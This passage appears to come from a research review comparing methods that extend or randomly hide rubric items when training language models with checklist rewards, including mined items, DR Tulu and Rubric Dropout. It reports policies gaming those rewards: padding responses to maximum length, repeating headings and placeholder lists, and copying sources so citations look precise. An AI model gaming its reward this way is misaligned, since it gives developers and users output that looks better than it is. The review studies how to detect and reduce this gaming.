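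The method mainly finds merits missing from a list. Zhang and colleagues sorted the medical revisions made with a single pair of answers and found that only 0.5% concerned communication quality or tone. Another 6.6% added penalties or prohibitions, and more of these came from good pairs than from excellent ones. The pool also contains ordinary answers from strong models that had not been trained against the list, so it probably includes few of the gamed responses that matter so much in the theory. In the RubricArmor experiments, training with this method's lists slightly lowered all three policies' HealthBench-Hard communication scores.

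### Adding items during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add to the checklist during training, based on the policy's current responses. At each step, they pair eight of these responses with eight from a control model, which is either the initial model or the policy's previous version. A language model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the checklist does not cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into weighted items. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new items per instruction, and the judge scores the current responses on the longer list.

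One of their examples concerns a test for carbon dioxide. The checklist's only item is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses pass, but one adds an unnecessary remark about calcium carbonate dissolving in acid. Comparing them can lead to a new item against such digressions.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding items to a checklist. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of yes/no criteria and that the checklist contains only some of them. The error in the training update is then at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but the result does not cover the harm from adding a wrong one.

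#### A direct comparison with the universal requirement

Rezaei and colleagues also ran the test that the RLCF paper lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written checklists alone, on those checklists plus Viswanathan and colleagues' universal requirement, and on the checklists plus newly mined items. The first column of scores is based on human-written checklists for instructions not used in training.

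| Training reward | Held-out checklists | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written checklist | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With universal requirement | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With items from comparison with the initial model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| With items from comparison with the previous version | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

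The universal requirement lowered the checklist score and the plain AlpacaEval score but raised the length-controlled one. One would expect this from a criterion that discourages padding but loses some coverage, though the paper doesn't report response lengths. The mined items did better on every measure here. Their lead over the universal requirement is about 10 points on plain AlpacaEval but only 0.1 or 1.2 points after correction for length, so the universal requirement comes closest to them on the measure most relevant to directness.

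In a second experiment, on expert science questions, adding the universal requirement raised all four scores by only 0.2 to 1.5 points. The mined items again did better, except that one version scored 80.0 on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 80.1 for the universal requirement. Rezaei and colleagues overlook this near-tie when they write that their method is consistently better across all benchmarks.

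The comparison favors mined items overall, but it tests about eight of them against one universal requirement. Rezaei and colleagues don't report that requirement's weight, which could determine how much effect it has. They also didn't train with both additions together, so the results don't show whether a fixed criterion would still help once the list has mined items.

#### Lists that change as a research agent trains

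In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long answers with citations. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes permanent checklist items. At each training step, it reads the policy's latest answers and adds temporary items, with positive ones to reward strengths and newly found facts and negative ones to penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise.

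To limit the amount of judging, Shao and colleagues discard temporary items on which all responses score the same. They rank the rest by how widely the scores vary and keep only the top ones. Training without the temporary items lowered the average benchmark score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. This result combines the effects of new facts and of items that penalize bad habits, so it doesn't show how much the method reduces gaming.

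They also compared training with a single general prompt for the judge to training with fixed checklists, over 500 steps. The average score was 54.7 before training, 54.8 with the general prompt and 56.7 with checklists based on search results. They write that the general prompt did worse than no training, which is true on three of the four benchmarks but not on average. Because the general prompt replaced the checklist, this comparison doesn't test adding general criteria to one.

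### Hiding items at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from RubricArmor's, leaves the wording of the checklist unchanged. At each step, it hides a random share of the items, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All responses to the same instruction are scored on the same items, so their scores remain comparable. The judge grades the full list anyway, so the method requires no extra grading.

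Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established explanation, that a policy cannot rely on a trick that satisfies one item if that item is often hidden. Suppose two responses each lead the rest of their group by 10 points. One gets its lead from a single item with a weight of 10, and the other from ten items with a weight of 1 each. If each item has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 5, but the first is either 0 or 10, while the second usually stays between 3 and 7. Hiding items therefore makes the reward for a single-item trick noisier without reducing its average.

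#### Two measures of overcrediting

To measure hacking, they have the training judge and a stronger judge grade the same answers to benchmark questions, using the benchmark's own checklists. The *proxy–gold gap* is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's score. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of all items that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects.

Suppose a checklist has ten items of equal weight. The training judge credits eight. The stronger judge credits five of those eight and one that the training judge rejected. The scores are 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. The overclaim fraction is 30%, because the training judge credits three items that the stronger judge does not. The gap is smaller because the item that only the stronger judge credits offsets one of those three.

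Both measures estimate judge error (R − R* in the earlier notation). Neither detects an incomplete checklist, because both judges grade the same items.

#### Results

The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The lower three rows are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Measure | Medicine, all items | Medicine, half hidden | Science, all items | Science, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
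| Best score from stronger judge | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late score from stronger judge | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Proxy–gold gap (points) | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim fraction (%) | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and overclaiming remained high. The best scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could stop the ordinary run at its peak would do better than one who continued the dropout run to step 600. Hiding 60% of the items lowered the late medical score to 27.7, below its level in the run with all items.

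Chance may account for some of the gains. Yang and colleagues repeated dropout runs in only one setting, medicine with a 4-billion-parameter policy. With half the items hidden, the two runs had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout scored 23.2. That is a gain of three points in one run and none in the other. The 7-point gain in science is larger than the difference between these two runs, but it comes from a single run.

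A variant called block dropout groups checklist items with similar wording and hides each group as a unit. If three items repeat one requirement, hiding each independently with a 50% chance removes the requirement one time in eight, while hiding them as a block removes it half the time. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, block dropout added 0.8 points to the late score in medicine and 1.5 in science.

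### Faults that no item names

Hiding checklist items through dropout cannot create a penalty for a fault that no item covers, such as signing off twice. It can only weaken the incentive behind the fault, and only if that incentive depends on a few items. Dropout has the least effect on padding that gains credit on many items, as in the response above with ten small advantages.

The evidence fits this limit. Late in the ordinary science run, every response reached the maximum length, and the text was largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. Responses were more varied with dropout, but the paper doesn't report whether readers or judges found them more direct. On HealthBench items about communication, the stronger judge's pass rate at step 600 was 35.4% without dropout and 35.9% with half the items hidden. On items about adapting to the user's context, the corresponding rates were 31.3%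 and 44.0%.

Mining new checklist items gives better coverage, although a fault has to appear in a response before an item can be added for it. This matters less than it might seem, because training hasn't rewarded a fault that has never appeared, and Rezaei and colleagues add items before they compute rewards for the responses in which a fault first appears.

The harder part is noticing the fault and acting on it while responses still differ. If the control model is the policy's previous version, both may have the same bad habit, so comparing them won't reveal it. The initial model provides a clearer contrast. But under GRPO, a new checklist item has no effect if every current response already has the habit. A general criterion has the same limitation, but it can act from the first step, while the habit is still rare.

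The method in *DR Tulu* also drops an item once every response passes it. This does no harm at that step, but the fault can return without penalty until the language model detects it and writes the item again. RubricArmor instead aims to anticipate faults, so it is limited to those its attacker can generate. In all these methods, a new item also applies to only one instruction, so the same fault may need to be found again for others.

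Supporters of repair can reply that mined items may themselves cover directness or tone. For example, Rezaei and colleagues' method produced the item "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which could apply to almost any request. About 8% of the changes they analyzed fell into a group on overall quality and gaming. Such items are worded as general criteria, though each belongs to one checklist.

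Items added to a checklist can still have too little weight. One instruction in Rezaei and colleagues' data asks for an economical way to make a chemical from glyoxal. Comparison with the initial model added 13 items, including one with a weight of 3 that requires the response to be concise and contain only necessary steps. Five other new items, with a combined weight of 13, require material on monitoring the reaction, purifying the product, alternative routes, costs and scaling up. A policy could earn more reward by including all this material than by staying concise. The judge also has to decide which steps are "necessary", which is no easier than deciding whether an answer is direct.

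Repairing checklists and writing general criteria therefore overlap more than the rival view suggests. Sun and colleagues and He and colleagues each wrote criteria against self-praise after seeing it in early runs, which amounts to mining criteria by hand. A developer could also collect the automatically mined items that recur across instructions and apply them to every response from the next run onward. Neither Rezaei and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues tested this.
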